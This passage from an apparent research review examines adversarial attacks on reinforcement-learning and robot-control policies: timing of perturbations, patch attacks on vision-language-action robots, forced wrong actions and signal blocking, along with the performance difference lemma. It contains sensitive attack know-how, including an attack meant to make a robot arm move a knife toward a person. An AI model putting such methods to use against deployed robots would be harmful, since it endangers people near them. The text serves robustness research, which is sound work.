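expected loss = [V(s, m) − Q(s, m, ã)] + E[V(s′, m′) − V(s′, m̃)]

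where E stands for the average over what may happen next. The first bracket is the error cost, with Q calculated as if the memory stayed correct. The second is the cost of going on with a false memory.

Suppose an arm is reaching for a target, and one false image makes the agent estimate the target's position too far to the left. The next small movement may barely change, so the error does almost no harm at that step. But if the false position stays in memory, the arm may miss the target later, at a step where the observation is clean. The false image can also do more damage than forcing the worst action at the perturbed step, which cannot happen if the policy has no memory.

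Zhang and colleagues found that early perturbations do more harm, and they take this as a sign that the agent's memory carries errors forward. But the body carries errors forward too, since a walking figure that falls in the first half of an episode starts the second half on the floor, whatever is in its memory. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving the agent a correct memory halfway through the episode and leaving its body where it is. The results from perturbing every fourth frame suggest that three clean images undo most of the effect of one perturbed image on the memory.

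In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how errors persist through the physical situation a robot is left in. They attacked vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These policies usually learn by imitating demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning, so attacking them tests whether the pattern extends beyond reinforcement learning. The main policy, OpenVLA-OFT, controlled a simulated robot arm. The researchers disturbed it for a while with a crafted patch covering about 5 percent of each camera image, then removed the patch and let the policy continue from wherever the robot had ended up.

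When they removed the patch as soon as it began to affect the robot's actions, the policy completed 78 percent of a set of long tasks. When they removed it two seconds later, the policy completed only 36 percent. In a set of shorter tasks, the figure fell from 97 to 39 percent. The undisturbed policy completed all the episodes in this comparison from the same points, so a lack of remaining time can't explain the difference.

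The direction of the errors mattered more than their size. In the long tasks, errors of the same size but in random directions left 90 percent of the episodes recoverable after the same two seconds, and errors that always pointed in one randomly chosen direction left 87 percent recoverable. This agrees with the older result from car racing, where only some steering angles led to a crash.

Every failed episode ended because the robot ran out of steps, and no object left its workspace. The policy seems to have got into positions from which it made too little progress, whereas a missed ball in Pong loses the point at one identifiable moment. But Wu and colleagues varied how long the perturbation lasted, not which part of the task it hit, so a short perturbation at a critical moment might still do much more harm than the same one elsewhere.

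*BadWAM* (2026) describes a similar build-up in policies that predict future images along with the robot's actions. In one example, the arm starts plausibly, drifts off course, knocks over nearby objects and fails to grasp the second object. Across many attacked episodes, the failed ones had accumulated much larger changes in the robot's actions than the successful ones. The paper concludes that such failures often come from progressive drift rather than a single bad action. This is evidence against a general rule that fragility is concentrated in a few decisive states, although a better-timed attack might still cause failure faster.

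Counting steps is also harder with these policies. As *ActFovea* (2026) points out, many of them choose a chunk of several movements at a time and carry it out before taking a new observation. OpenVLA-OFT chooses eight movements per observation, which take 0.4 seconds, so one false observation can affect eight steps.

### Should an attacker strike a robot arm early or late?

*ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several timings for an attack on a robot arm. The attack is meant to make the robot break a safety rule, for example by moving a knife too close to a person. The timing test used one scenario and one policy, Baku, which also learns from demonstrations.

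Perturbing every frame succeeded in every run, while perturbing every second or third frame succeeded less often. An adaptive schedule that perturbed many frames early in the movement and fewer towards the end succeeded about as often as perturbing every frame, although it perturbed only one frame in 3.05 on average.

The adaptive schedule is best compared with the attack on every third frame, because they perturbed almost the same number of frames. The adaptive schedule did better, so placement mattered. But its perturbations were both earlier and closer together, and either could explain the result. The finding also may not carry over to other tasks, because each attack was tested in only one scenario, with 20 runs.

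*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the opposite assumption about timing. It divides a robot's task into rough positioning, the main manipulation and a precise final stage, and designs the attack with exponentially greater weight on later steps. Both assumptions are reasonable, because an early push has more time to carry the arm off course, while a late error leaves less time to correct it and comes when the task demands the most precision.

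The answer may depend on the goal of the attack. Bringing a knife close to a person takes time because the arm has to travel, but an error of a centimetre as the fingers close may be enough to make a gripper miss a cup. One could test this by applying the same perturbation for the same number of steps during the approach, the grasp and the transport, and at random times. Wu and colleagues' method would suit this test because it can restart an episode from exactly the same state.

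## What do the reported percentages count?

Qu and colleagues ruined a DQN policy's games of Breakout by perturbing six frames in each, which they described as about 1 percent of the frames. They divided 6 by 535, the average number of frames in a game. But an attack that makes the paddle miss the ball also ends the game sooner, so the percentage depends on whether they averaged games with or without the attack.

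The 535 is probably the length of the attacked games in frames. Qu and colleagues report that perturbing fewer than 50 frames shortened games of Breakout considerably. The undisturbed policy scored 16 times as many points, so a normal game should last several times as long. Six frames are 1.1 percent of an attacked game, but would be 0.3 percent of a normal one if it lasts 2,000 frames, which is only a rough estimate.

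The 1.1 percent figure is the share of frames played that were tampered with, so it is the one to use for detecting an attack. The smaller figure, perhaps 0.3 percent, is the one to use for how little interference is enough to ruin a normal game. Neither figure is the share of decisive states. If frames of the kind the attacker selected kept appearing at the same rate, an undisturbed game of 2,000 frames would contain about 22 of them. The attacker needed only about six because the policy had run out of lives by then.

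In other studies, the same correction raises the percentage of steps attacked. Fan and colleagues describe their attack on the left turn as perturbing about 10 percent of the steps in an episode, which fits three steps out of the maximum of 30. But a collision ends the drive early. When they attacked every step, they perturbed only 17 to 23 steps on average. If the drives with three attacked steps were about as short, the attack perturbed 13 to 18 percent of the steps.

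### A ball, a life or a whole game

Sun and colleagues needed two perturbed steps to make the policy lose one ball in Pong. At that rate, making it lose a whole game to 21 points takes at least 42 perturbed steps.

Sun and colleagues criticise the earlier attack by Kos and Song for needing about 120 perturbed steps per episode. That episode was a whole game, though. If the policy lost all 21 points, 120 perturbations come to just under six per point. The gap between the two methods is then about threefold, and not sixtyfold as the raw counts suggest. (If the policy lost fewer points, each one cost the attacker more.)

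The percentage of steps attacked changes less than the number of steps when the unit changes from one ball to a whole game. When Sun and colleagues reran the preference rule, it attacked six steps in Pong, or 9.0 percent, and five in Breakout, or 4.5 percent. These figures imply about 67 steps of play per ball in Pong and 111 in Breakout, so the two steps attacked by their own method are 3.0 and 1.8 percent. At 67 steps per ball, a Pong game of 21 balls lasts about 1,400 steps, which is not far from the 1,250 implied by Kos and Song's attack on every tenth frame. The share for a whole game of Pong is therefore also about 3 percent.

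The same arithmetic supports reading 535 as a length under attack. Five lives of 111 steps come to 555, which is close to 535, although the policies were different and the match may be partly luck.

Qu and colleagues' results for fewer frames show how the damage builds up over the five lives. The DQN policy scored 224 undisturbed, 144.3 when they perturbed an average of 1.2 frames per game, 51.6 with 4.5 frames, and 13.7 with 6.0. These scores are roughly as expected if each perturbed frame led to the loss of one life. "One frame per life" is therefore a better description than "six frames per game", because it would still make sense in a version of Breakout with three lives or ten.

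Counting failures per episode is a fair measure when a single failure ends the episode, as a fall does in the standard version of Hopper. Comparing these counts across studies is misleading when one study counts lost balls and another counts lost games.

### How long is a step?

In Atari games, a policy usually chooses an action once every four frames. At 60 frames per second, each of these steps lasts 67 milliseconds, so the two perturbed steps that make the policy lose a ball in Pong last 0.13 seconds. If the policy chose an action on every frame instead, an attacker would have to perturb about eight steps to send the paddle equally far off course. The percentage of steps perturbed would hardly change, because the game would also have four times as many steps.

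For the robot tasks, Sun and colleagues' figure of 20 milliseconds for five steps looks too low. In the standard versions, steps are longer than the 4 milliseconds they give, and they differ from robot to robot:

| Task | Steps perturbed | Standard length of a step | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 8 ms | 8 ms |
| Walker2d | 3 | 8 ms | 24 ms |
| InvertedPendulum | 2 | 40 ms | 80 ms |
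| HalfCheetah | 5 | 50 ms | 250 ms |

Unless Sun and colleagues changed these settings, the attack on HalfCheetah took a quarter of a second. (The 4 milliseconds may be the time their computer needed to calculate a step.) HalfCheetah withstood five times as much interference as Hopper when measured in steps, and about 30 times as much when measured in time.

A perturbed step can also involve more than one image. The policies that Lin and colleagues attacked received the last four images together, so an attacker who alters the network's input at one step can alter all four. An attacker who alters the screen itself for one step would change only one image, but that image would stay in the input for four decisions. A paper could report either attack as one perturbed step.

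### A faint change, a bright pixel and a full turn of the wheel

The share of perturbed steps does not show what the attacker did at each step. The table compares three of the Atari attacks, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures are upper limits for a single image, and the Euclidean size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

| Attack | Pixels changed | Change per pixel | Sum of changes | Euclidean size |
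|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kos and Song | 1,764 | 0.001 | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| Lin and colleagues | 7,056 | 0.007 | 49 | 0.59 |
| Qu and colleagues, one pixel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The one-pixel attack is the smallest of the three by the sum of the changes but the largest by Euclidean size, and it is the only one a person might see. The ball in Breakout is a pixel or two across at this resolution, so the network may respond to a bright pixel in the right place as if it were a second ball. That would be a different weakness from the one Kos and Song exploited, where thousands of invisible changes add up.

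The single-step attack in TORCS is an even stronger intervention. Sun and colleagues allowed the wrong steering angle to be anything from −1 to 1, the full range of the wheel, and they give no upper limit for the false sensor readings that would produce it. The policy's observations included the car's speed and its distance from the centre of the road, and a reading that puts the car on the wrong side of the road is not a small perturbation. The result shows that interfering for one step can be enough to cause a crash, but not how small the interference can be. Sun and colleagues tried steering angles at intervals of 0.01, so they could have reported the smallest steering error that causes a crash at each step. A bend where an error of 0.1 causes a crash is far more dangerous than one where only a full turn of the wheel does.

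In their 2025 paper, Fan and colleagues write both limits into the definition of the attack. Let x_t be 1 if the attacker perturbs step t and 0 otherwise, and let δ_t be the change to the observation. The attacker must then satisfy

‖δ_t‖∞ ≤ ε at every step, and Σ x_t ≤ Γ over the episode

Under the first condition, no number in the observation may change by more than ε, and under the second, the attacker may perturb at most Γ steps. An attacker with a larger ε usually needs a smaller Γ, so a count of perturbed steps means little unless ε is reported too.

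Perturbing a step also doesn't always produce a wrong action. Fan and colleagues (2024) found that collisions became more frequent when they let a trained attacker perturb more steps, and they attribute this to perturbations sometimes failing. Some of the roughly three steps per episode were therefore probably second attempts. Sun and colleagues used a method that they say never fails, so the two counts aren't quite comparable.

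### What the same number of random steps would do

To show that timing matters, an experiment has to hold everything else fixed, including the wrong action. Crossing two choices gives four conditions:

| | Harmful wrong action | Random action |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen steps** | the usual attack | tests whether the moment alone is enough |
| **Random steps** | tests whether any moment would do | tests general sensitivity to error |

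If harmful actions at random steps do as much damage as the usual attack, the policy is fragile everywhere, not just in a few decisive states. Most early studies report only the top left cell of the table.

Sun and colleagues had the data to fill in the bottom left cell for TORCS. Their map of one drive shows which steering angles lead to a crash at each step, so the share of steps with at least one fatal angle is the crash rate of an attacker who picks a step at random and then steers as badly as possible. They plot the map but don't report this share. Their other TORCS policy allows a rough guess, because the look-ahead rule mostly selected steps 105 to 135 for it. If only those 31 steps out of 400 were dangerous, attacking at a random step would cause a crash about 8 percent of the time. If half the steps had a fatal angle, the figure would be 50 percent, and "one step in 400" would understate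 how much of the drive is dangerous.

Forcing random actions is easier, but in Pong it can make a decisive moment look harmless. The six actions produce only three movements, so a random action is right a third of the time, and two in a row both move the paddle the wrong way only one time in nine. This control is better suited to studying accidental slips than attacks.

Recent work on teams of agents has added some of these controls. *SAJA* (2025) compares crafted perturbations with random ones of the same size, applied to the observations, the actions or both. This tests whether the direction of the change matters, but not the timing. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests timing by comparing attacks that start where a trained model predicts the largest total drop in Q with attacks that start at random. Each attack is a burst lasting several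 steps. If the bursts are equally long in both conditions, this removes the problem in Kos and Song's experiment, where the effective perturbations were probably also closer together in time.

### The lowest of many numbers

Lin and colleagues arrived at 25 percent by trying many thresholds. For each game and algorithm, they found the lowest share of perturbed steps that reduced the return as much as attacking every step, then averaged these shares. Because they picked each threshold after seeing the results, an attacker who had to fix it in advance would probably do worse. The average also doesn't show how much the games differ.

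Sun and colleagues say the older rule needs 25 percent for "the same applications" as their own attack, but Lin and colleagues had tested only one of those three applications, Pong. When Sun and colleagues reran the rule themselves, it needed 9.0 percent in Pong, 4.5 percent in Breakout and 20 percent in TORCS. Their look-ahead rule improved on these figures by a factor of 3 in Pong, 2.5 in Breakout and 80 in TORCS. Only the TORCS improvement is dramatic, and it comes from the one task where the policy's confidence did not match the danger.

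Their own method also uses a threshold, attacking only when the predicted damage exceeds it. In Pong, the method worked well at any threshold from 9 to 56, so a lucky choice is unlikely to explain the result. The range in Breakout was narrower, from 23 to 43.

The preference rule did less well in a more recent rerun. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested it on a DQN policy that scored 355.8 in Breakout when not attacked. The rule lowered the score to 57.7, while a simpler attack on every step lowered it to 34.3. He, Yu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding the critical frames and setting the threshold.

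That may be part of it, but their other results suggest a second cause. When the attacker had no access to the policy and had to craft the perturbations on a substitute, the order reversed, with the preference rule leaving the policy with 68.3 points and the attack on every step leaving it with 118.3. Timing alone can hardly explain why perturbing fewer steps did more damage. The two attacks probably also crafted each perturbation differently, as they did in the original papers. The rerun also gives its scores without the number of perturbed steps, so it can neither confirm nor refute the 25 percent.

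The 1 percent in Breakout is itself the lowest of four results. Qu and colleagues attacked policies trained with four algorithms, changing one pixel per frame:

| Algorithm | Undisturbed score | Frames perturbed | Score under attack | Next smaller number of frames reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 224 | 6.0 | 13.7 | 4.5 |
| PPO2 | 266.4 | 27.3 | 14.4 | none |
| ACKTR | 464.6 | 73.2 | 13.1 | none |
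| A2C | 390.7 | 88.8 | 12.6 | none |

If all the attacked games lasted about 535 frames, which is plausible because their final scores are similar, the shares run from 1 percent for DQN to 17 percent for A2C. But the last column makes even this ranking doubtful. Qu and colleagues report two weaker attacks on DQN, which show its score falling step by step. For the other three policies, the weakest attack they report already ruined the score, so ten frames might have been enough for PPO2 too.

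Each row also comes from only one trained policy. Qu and colleagues averaged over 30 runs, which shows how much the result varies between games, but not how much it would vary if someone trained the same algorithm again.

### What a study should report

None of the percentages in these studies applies to deep reinforcement learning in general, and they are especially misleading when compared between studies. One step in 400 in TORCS is 0.25 percent, and three steps in 30 at the junction are 10 percent. This looks like a fortyfold difference in fragility, but the counts differ only by a factor of three, and most of the rest comes from how much uneventful driving each episode contained.

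The low counts are true of the particular policies tested, whatever denominator is used for the percentages. A single wrong turn of the wheel crashed the simulated car, and two wrong moves lost the ball. The evidence on timing is also sound where researchers kept the policy, the kind of perturbation and the budget the same and changed only the moment, as Xiong and Chang in effect did with their driver based on a vision-language model.

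Fan and colleagues come close to good practice in the 2025 paper, where they state a limit on the number of perturbed steps and on the size of each change, and give the average number of attacks next to the collision rate. For others to be able to interpret a claim about a few decisive steps, a study needs to report at least:

- the number of perturbed steps, how many of them changed the action, and the average length of an episode both with and without the attack
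- what counts as a failure (a lost ball, a lost life, a lost game or a crash) and how many perturbed steps each one took
- how long a step lasts in seconds, and how many images or sensor readings the attacker altered at each one
- the largest change allowed to the observation or, for a forced action, how far it was from the action the policy would have taken
- the damage from the same number of perturbations at random times, in runs of the same length and with equally harmful wrong actions, and the damage from random forced actions
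- every threshold tried, with the final result measured on episodes that played no part in choosing it
- the number of policies trained separately with each algorithm, and how much the result differed between them

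## When does one wrong action cost a whole episode?

In TORCS, one wrong steering action was enough to crash the simulated car. In Pong, one wrong move did no harm, but two in a row lost the ball. The same mathematical result covers both cases. It expresses the total loss from any set of wrong actions as a sum of the losses from individual errors, and it specifies the states in which those losses count.

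### The performance difference lemma

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π, and let π′ be the same agent with some of its actions changed, whether by an attacker or by accident. An episode has T steps. V_t(s) and Q_t(s, a) are the state value and action value at step t under the original policy π, without discounting. Then

J(π) − J(π′) = E [ Σ ( V_t(s_t) − Q_t(s_t, a_t) ) ]

where the sum runs over all T steps and E is the average over episodes played by the deviating agent π′. Each term in the sum is an error cost, so the return lost by deviating is the sum of the error costs along the way.

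This is the performance difference lemma. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved it for discounted rewards in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, to find out how much changing a policy improves performance. A lecture note, *Performance Difference Lemma*, gives the version for fixed-length episodes as an exercise.

The proof is short. The value of an action is the reward for the step plus the value of the state it leads to, on average. The expected error cost at step t is therefore the average of

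V_t(s_t) − V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − r_t

When we add these up over the episode, every V except the first and last cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The last V, after the final step, is zero because no rewards remain. This leaves V_1(s_1), the original policy's expected return from the start, minus the rewards the deviating agent collected. On average, that difference is J(π) − J(π′).

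The error costs in this sum are for the states that the deviating agent visits, which may be quite different from those of an undisturbed episode. But each error cost is calculated from the original policy's values, so it measures the loss if the agent makes no further mistakes.

If the agent deviates at only one step, every other term is zero on average, because at those steps it does what the original policy would have done. Only the error cost of the one wrong action is left:

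J(π) − J(π′) = E [ V_k(s_k) − Q_k(s_k, a) ]

for a wrong action a at step k. One wrong action therefore costs the whole episode if its error cost equals all the return the agent could still expect, and if the agent has collected little before that.

### Three junctions in a hundred steps

Suppose an agent follows a route of 100 steps and receives its only reward, 1, on arrival. Three of the steps are junctions, where a wrong action leads to a dead end and the agent gets nothing. At each of the other 97 steps, a wrong action wastes a little time and lowers the final reward by 0.001, so wrong actions at all 97 would lower it by 0.097.

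One error at a random step costs, on average,

(3 × 1 + 97 × 0.001) / 100 = 0.031

One error at a junction lowers the return by 1, about 32 times the average loss from an error at a randomly chosen step. Errors at all 97 ordinary steps together lower it by 0.097, less than a tenth of the loss from one junction error. The measure of concentration introduced earlier adds up the loss from the worst action at each step of an undisturbed episode. The total is 3.097, and 97 percent of it comes from 3 percent of the steps.

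An agent that errs at all 100 steps loses 1, not 3.097, because it only had 1 to lose. The lemma gives the same total. If the first junction is at step 20, the agent loses 0.019 before reaching it and the remaining 0.981 there. After that it is in a dead end, where no action makes a difference, so the other 80 errors add no loss.

The advantage of good timing depends mainly on how many steps are fatal. If a share p of the steps is fatal and the others cost almost nothing, one well-placed error does about 1/p times as much damage as one random error. It also depends on the budget, since an attacker who can cause many errors at random will probably hit a junction sooner or later:

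| Errors at random steps | Chance of hitting a junction | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 percent | 0.03 |
| 5 | 14 percent | 0.15 |
| 10 | 27 percent | 0.28 |
| 21 | 51 percent | 0.52 |
| 50 | 88 percent | 0.88 |

With a budget of 50, perfect timing does only 13 percent more damage than random timing, even though the task is as concentrated as before. Comparing chosen steps with random ones is therefore most informative when the budget is small.

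### When it takes two errors in a row

The example would be closer to Pong if the agent had two steps at each junction in which to make the turn, and reached the dead end only if it got both wrong. It would then lose 0.001 for getting just one wrong, as it does for an error anywhere else.

In an undisturbed episode, no step is now decisive. The worst action reduces the return by only 0.001 at each of the 100 steps, so the measure shows no concentration. Yet two errors in the right place still lose the agent its entire return. In the lemma's sum, the first error accounts for 0.001 of the loss and the second for the remaining 0.999, because the first error brings the agent into a decisive state that it would never have visited otherwise.

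Measuring how much each wrong action lowers the return of an otherwise undisturbed episode can therefore understate how fragile a policy is. To find weaknesses of this kind, an experimenter would have to start a short series of wrong actions at each step and measure how much the whole series lowers the return.

In this example, the measured importance of timing also depends heavily on the control. Two errors at independently chosen random steps fall on the same junction in 3 of 4,950 cases, or 0.06 percent. Two adjacent errors starting at a random step do so in 3 of 99 cases, or 3 percent. Comparing two well-placed consecutive errors with two scattered ones would therefore overstate the importance of timing about fiftyfold, because most of the difference comes from the errors being adjacent. Kos and Song's comparison in Pong has this problem.

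### Recoverability

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert such as a human driver, studied a similar question before anyone attacked deep policies. They asked what happens after the program makes a mistake. According to *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), the mistake changes the program's next input, and because the program has not learned how to recover, it drifts further from what the expert would have done.

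Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the learner disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states that the expert visits. Then over T steps

extra cost ≤ T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect. With 100 steps and a disagreement of 1 percent, the bound is 100, which is the highest possible cost.

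Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some tasks do show this quadratic growth. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and uses each of its own outputs as the input for the next. Its expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

If every slip turns all later outputs from right to wrong until another slip turns them back, an error rate of 1 percent produces about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100 outputs, compared with one if slips didn't affect later outputs.

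Ross and colleagues also prove a second bound, which depends on whether mistakes can be repaired. Let u be the largest error cost in any state that the learner visits, assuming that the expert takes over after the mistake. If ε is now the share of disagreements in the states that the learner itself visits, then

extra cost ≤ uTε

This follows from the lemma, with the expert as the original policy and the learner as the deviating agent. The learner makes Tε mistakes on average and loses at most u from each. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and doesn't grow with the length of the task. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

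In the original junction example, u is 1 because a wrong turn loses the whole return. An agent that errs in 1 percent of its steps makes an average of one error per 100-step episode, so the bound is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the errors fall at random, the true loss is about 0.031, and the bound is 32 times too high. If an attacker places the one error at a junction, the loss is 1. So this kind of bound estimates the harm from an attack well but greatly overestimates the harm from random errors.

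The error rate ε counts every disagreement with the expert equally, so a learner that always wastes time at one ordinary step has the same ε as one that always takes the wrong turn at the first junction.

A small u guarantees only that the expert would recover from a wrong action, not that the learner would. The same mistake can do the learner much more harm if it has never seen the states that follow. DAgger (dataset aggregation), the method that Ross and colleagues propose, addresses this by letting the learner act, asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, and adding the answers to the training data.

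### Doorways and cliffs

In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) assume that the task has only a few decisive states. They compare behavioural cloning, which copies the actions recorded in stored data, with offline reinforcement learning, which also uses the recorded rewards.

Their definition starts with the states that are not critical. Let Q* be the action value under the best possible policy, and let H be the effective length of the task, 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ. A state is non-critical if a large set of its actions satisfies

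max Q*(s, ·) − Q*(s, a) ≤ ε/H

and the remaining actions are worse by some larger amount. Here ε is a tolerance and not an error rate. Dividing it by H makes sense because of the lemma. An agent that takes a merely good action at every one of H steps loses at most H × ε/H = ε altogether. For the junction example, with H = 100 and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit per step is 0.001. The 97 ordinary steps are then non-critical, and the three junctions are critical.

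The further condition is that no policy spends more than a share p_c of its time in critical states. The theorem sets p_c to 1/H, or about one critical state per episode. Taken literally, this only suits tasks that keep the agent moving, because a policy that stopped in a critical state such as a doorway and stayed there would break the condition.

Kumar and colleagues give two examples in which they expect few critical states. A robot far from an object can approach it in many ways and correct itself later, but it has to be careful in the few steps when it grips the object. An agent crossing a wide space can take many directions, but only a few actions get it through a narrow doorway. Their opposite case is a path along a cliff, where a wrong step at any point loses the whole episode, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing when to attack.

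They tested the theory in small grid mazes built with one critical state, several, or only critical states. They also report results on simulated robot tasks, including three grasping tasks with expert data. In those three, offline reinforcement learning succeeded in 24, 50 and 52 percent of attempts after careful tuning, and cloning in 15, 17 and 33 percent. These results fit the theory, but they didn't count the critical states in these tasks, and other differences between the two methods could explain the gap. Their claim that tasks with few critical states are common in practice rests on the examples.

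The definition is also more useful to a learner than to someone worried about an attack, because it classes a state with many good actions and one disastrous action as non-critical. Karino and colleagues' variance measure similarly underrates such states.

### Planning for a limited number of errors

If a few errors can ruin an episode, an agent might plan a route that can withstand them. Standard robust planning methods assume the environment is as unfavorable as possible at every step, which leads to very cautious plans. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) proposed a model in which things can go wrong at most D times per episode. Fan and colleagues' budget Γ is the same kind of limit from the attacker's perspective.

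In the version of the model that is easy to solve, the planner works backwards from the last step and keeps track of how many deviations d are still possible. If d is at least 1, the value of a state is

v_t(s, d) = max over a of min { q_t(s, d, a), q̃_t(s, d − 1, a) }

Here q_t is the value of action a if it has its normal consequences, and q̃_t is its value if it has the worst consequences allowed, which leaves one fewer deviation. With d = 0, only the normal consequences are possible. This covers forced actions, because forcing a wrong action is the same as giving the agent's chosen action the consequences of the wrong one.

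The opponent in this calculation saves its deviations for the states where they do the most damage. In the original junction example with d = 1, a deviation at an ordinary step lowers the agent's return by 0.001, while one at a junction eliminates the whole return, so the worst-case opponent waits for a junction. After the last junction, the same deviation can lower the return by only 0.001.

The cap on how many errors a planner allows for can change the plan. In the version where a junction goes wrong only after two errors, suppose there is also a longer road without junctions that gives a return of 0.8. A planner who allows for one error expects 0.999 from the route with junctions and takes it. A planner who allows for two errors expects 0 from that route and takes the longer road, as does a planner who assumes that every step can go wrong.

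To choose the cap, Mannor and colleagues assume that deviations happen independently with small probabilities. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of deviations is at most

m + (L/3) × (1 + √(1 + 18m/L)), with L = log(1/δ)

where m is the expected number. With 100 steps and a 1 percent chance of an error at each, m is 1. For 99 percent certainty the formula gives 5.9, so allowing for five errors is enough. But the model then assumes that an opponent places those five errors. In the original example, five random errors hit a junction only 14 percent of the time, while the model treats failure as certain. The cap removes the unrealistic number of errors and keeps the unrealistic timing, which is reasonable against an attacker and still too pessimistic about accidents.

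Mannor and colleagues tried the method on a simulated shop that orders stock every day for 100 days and occasionally faces a rush of customers. When they set the cap near the expected number of rushes, the plan did about as well as one computed from the actual probability of a rush. Planning for no rushes, or for one every day, gave worse results.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that the planner has to know how many deviations have already happened, because the best action depends on how many are left. Mannor and colleagues have in mind events that anyone would notice, such as a storm or a market crash. A policy misled by an invisible change to its input doesn't know how many deviations have happened, so it can guarantee at most the value that the model calculates.

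### Blocking the signals to a balancing system

In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) found that one mistake need not be fatal when balancing an upright pendulum, although the task looks as if it should be. Their attacker blocks the signals between a controller and the system it balances. During a block, the motor keeps applying the last command it received.

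The simulated systems were a pendulum, a pole on a cart (cart-pole) and a small drone that moves in a vertical plane. Each had four controllers. One was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which engineers calculate from the equations of motion without learning. The other three were trained with reinforcement learning and also decide how long to wait before sending the next command. The attacker was a DQN that chose when to block and for how long, in ticks of 50 milliseconds for the pendulum and 40 for the other two.

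Haroon and colleagues prove a lower limit on the number of ticks an attacker has to block. They describe how far the system is from balance by

V(x) = xᵀPx

where the vector x lists the deviations in position, angle and speed, and the matrix P weights them. This V has nothing to do with the value of a state. It behaves like the square of a distance.

If the motor holds the neutral command that would keep a balanced system still, the system drifts away from balance by itself. Let G₁ be the largest factor by which the distance can grow in one tick. V is a squared distance, so it grows by at most G₁² per tick. Whenever a command gets through, the controller reduces V. After N blocked ticks, starting from V₀, we therefore have

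V ≤ V₀ × G₁^(2N)

whether the blocked ticks are consecutive or not. The system fails when V reaches a critical value V_crit. That requires V₀ × G₁^(2N) ≥ V_crit, and taking logarithms gives

N ≥ log(V_crit/V₀) / (2 log G₁)

For the pendulum, log(V_crit/V₀) is 3.29 and G₁ is 1.22, so N ≥ 3.29 / (2 × 0.199) = 8.3. The attacker must block at least 9 ticks, or 0.45 seconds. To fail, the pendulum has to get 5.2 times as far from balance as it started. With that distance growing by 22 percent per tick, it can get 4.9 times as far in eight ticks and 6.0 times as far in nine.

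The table compares this limit with two attacks on the LQR controller. For the first, which blocks the signal from the start for a fixed number of ticks, the table gives the smallest number that made at least 95 percent of episodes fail. For the second, the learned attacker, it gives the number of ticks that covers 95 percent of its episodes.

| System | G₁ | Lower limit | Block from the start | Learned attacker |
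|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.22 | 9 | 30 | 34 |
| Cart-pole | 1.23 | 3 | 30 | 35 |
| Drone | 1.26 | 5 | more than 80 | 31 |

The attacks needed far more ticks than the limit, partly because the limit assumes the system always drifts in the direction in which it falls fastest.

On the pendulum and the cart-pole, the learned attacker blocked the signal continuously from the first tick of every episode until the system fell. It did no better than the simple block from the start. An attack that blocked four ticks at every other decision, letting fresh commands through in between, toppled the pendulum in 3 percent of episodes and the cart-pole in none. How long the block lasted without interruption mattered much more than when it began.

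This is probably because a good controller always keeps the system close to balance, so one moment is much like another. The starting point affects the limit only logarithmically. If the controller has already brought V down to a tenth of its initial value, the limit for the pendulum rises from 9 ticks to 15. In the junction example, by contrast, moving an error by a single step can change the loss it causes from 0.001 to 1.

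In terms of the lemma, the first blocked tick reduces the return by almost nothing, because the controller would still recover if the block ended there. Each further tick reduces it more as the pendulum leans further. Eventually the pendulum reaches a state where one more blocked tick puts it beyond recovery, so a wrong action there is decisive. But the pendulum reaches that state only because earlier ticks were blocked.

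LQR is not a learned policy, so these results may not apply to learned ones. On the pendulum, the attacker also blocked the signal almost continuously against the three learned controllers. On the cart-pole, timing mattered against some of them. One learned controller sent a new command only about every 0.3 seconds. Against it, the attacker needed 0.40 seconds of blocking on average, while a simpler attack that started as soon as blocking would do any harm needed 0.91 seconds. In one episode, the learned attacker waited about a quarter of a second while the pole drifted, then blocked the signal until the pole fell. Timing also mattered on the drone, where the learned attacker made the LQR controller fail every time, often by splitting its blocking into two parts, while the simpler attack succeeded in only 58 percent of episodes.

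### Why two forced steps can still topple a pendulum

In InvertedPendulum, also a pole on a cart, Sun and colleagues needed only two perturbed steps, or 80 milliseconds at the standard step length. That is below the lower limit of three ticks for Haroon and colleagues' cart-pole, and far below the 30 needed for the block from the start.

The two results are compatible because the wrong actions differ. A blocked signal leaves the last command in place, and near balance that command is gentle, so the system falls at a rate set mainly by its own dynamics. Sun and colleagues' attacker chose the wrong action, so it could make the policy push the cart hard in the wrong direction. Haroon and colleagues note that a held command other than the neutral one also pushes the system, an effect their formula leaves out.

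A simplified calculation for their pendulum shows how much a push changes. Call the initial distance from balance 1, and suppose that each forced step multiplies the distance by 1.22 and then adds a push c in the same direction. After two steps the distance is

1.22² + c × (1.22 + 1) = 1.49 + 2.22c

The pendulum fails at a distance of 5.2, so a push of c = 1.7 per step is enough to get it there in two steps, compared with nine without a push.

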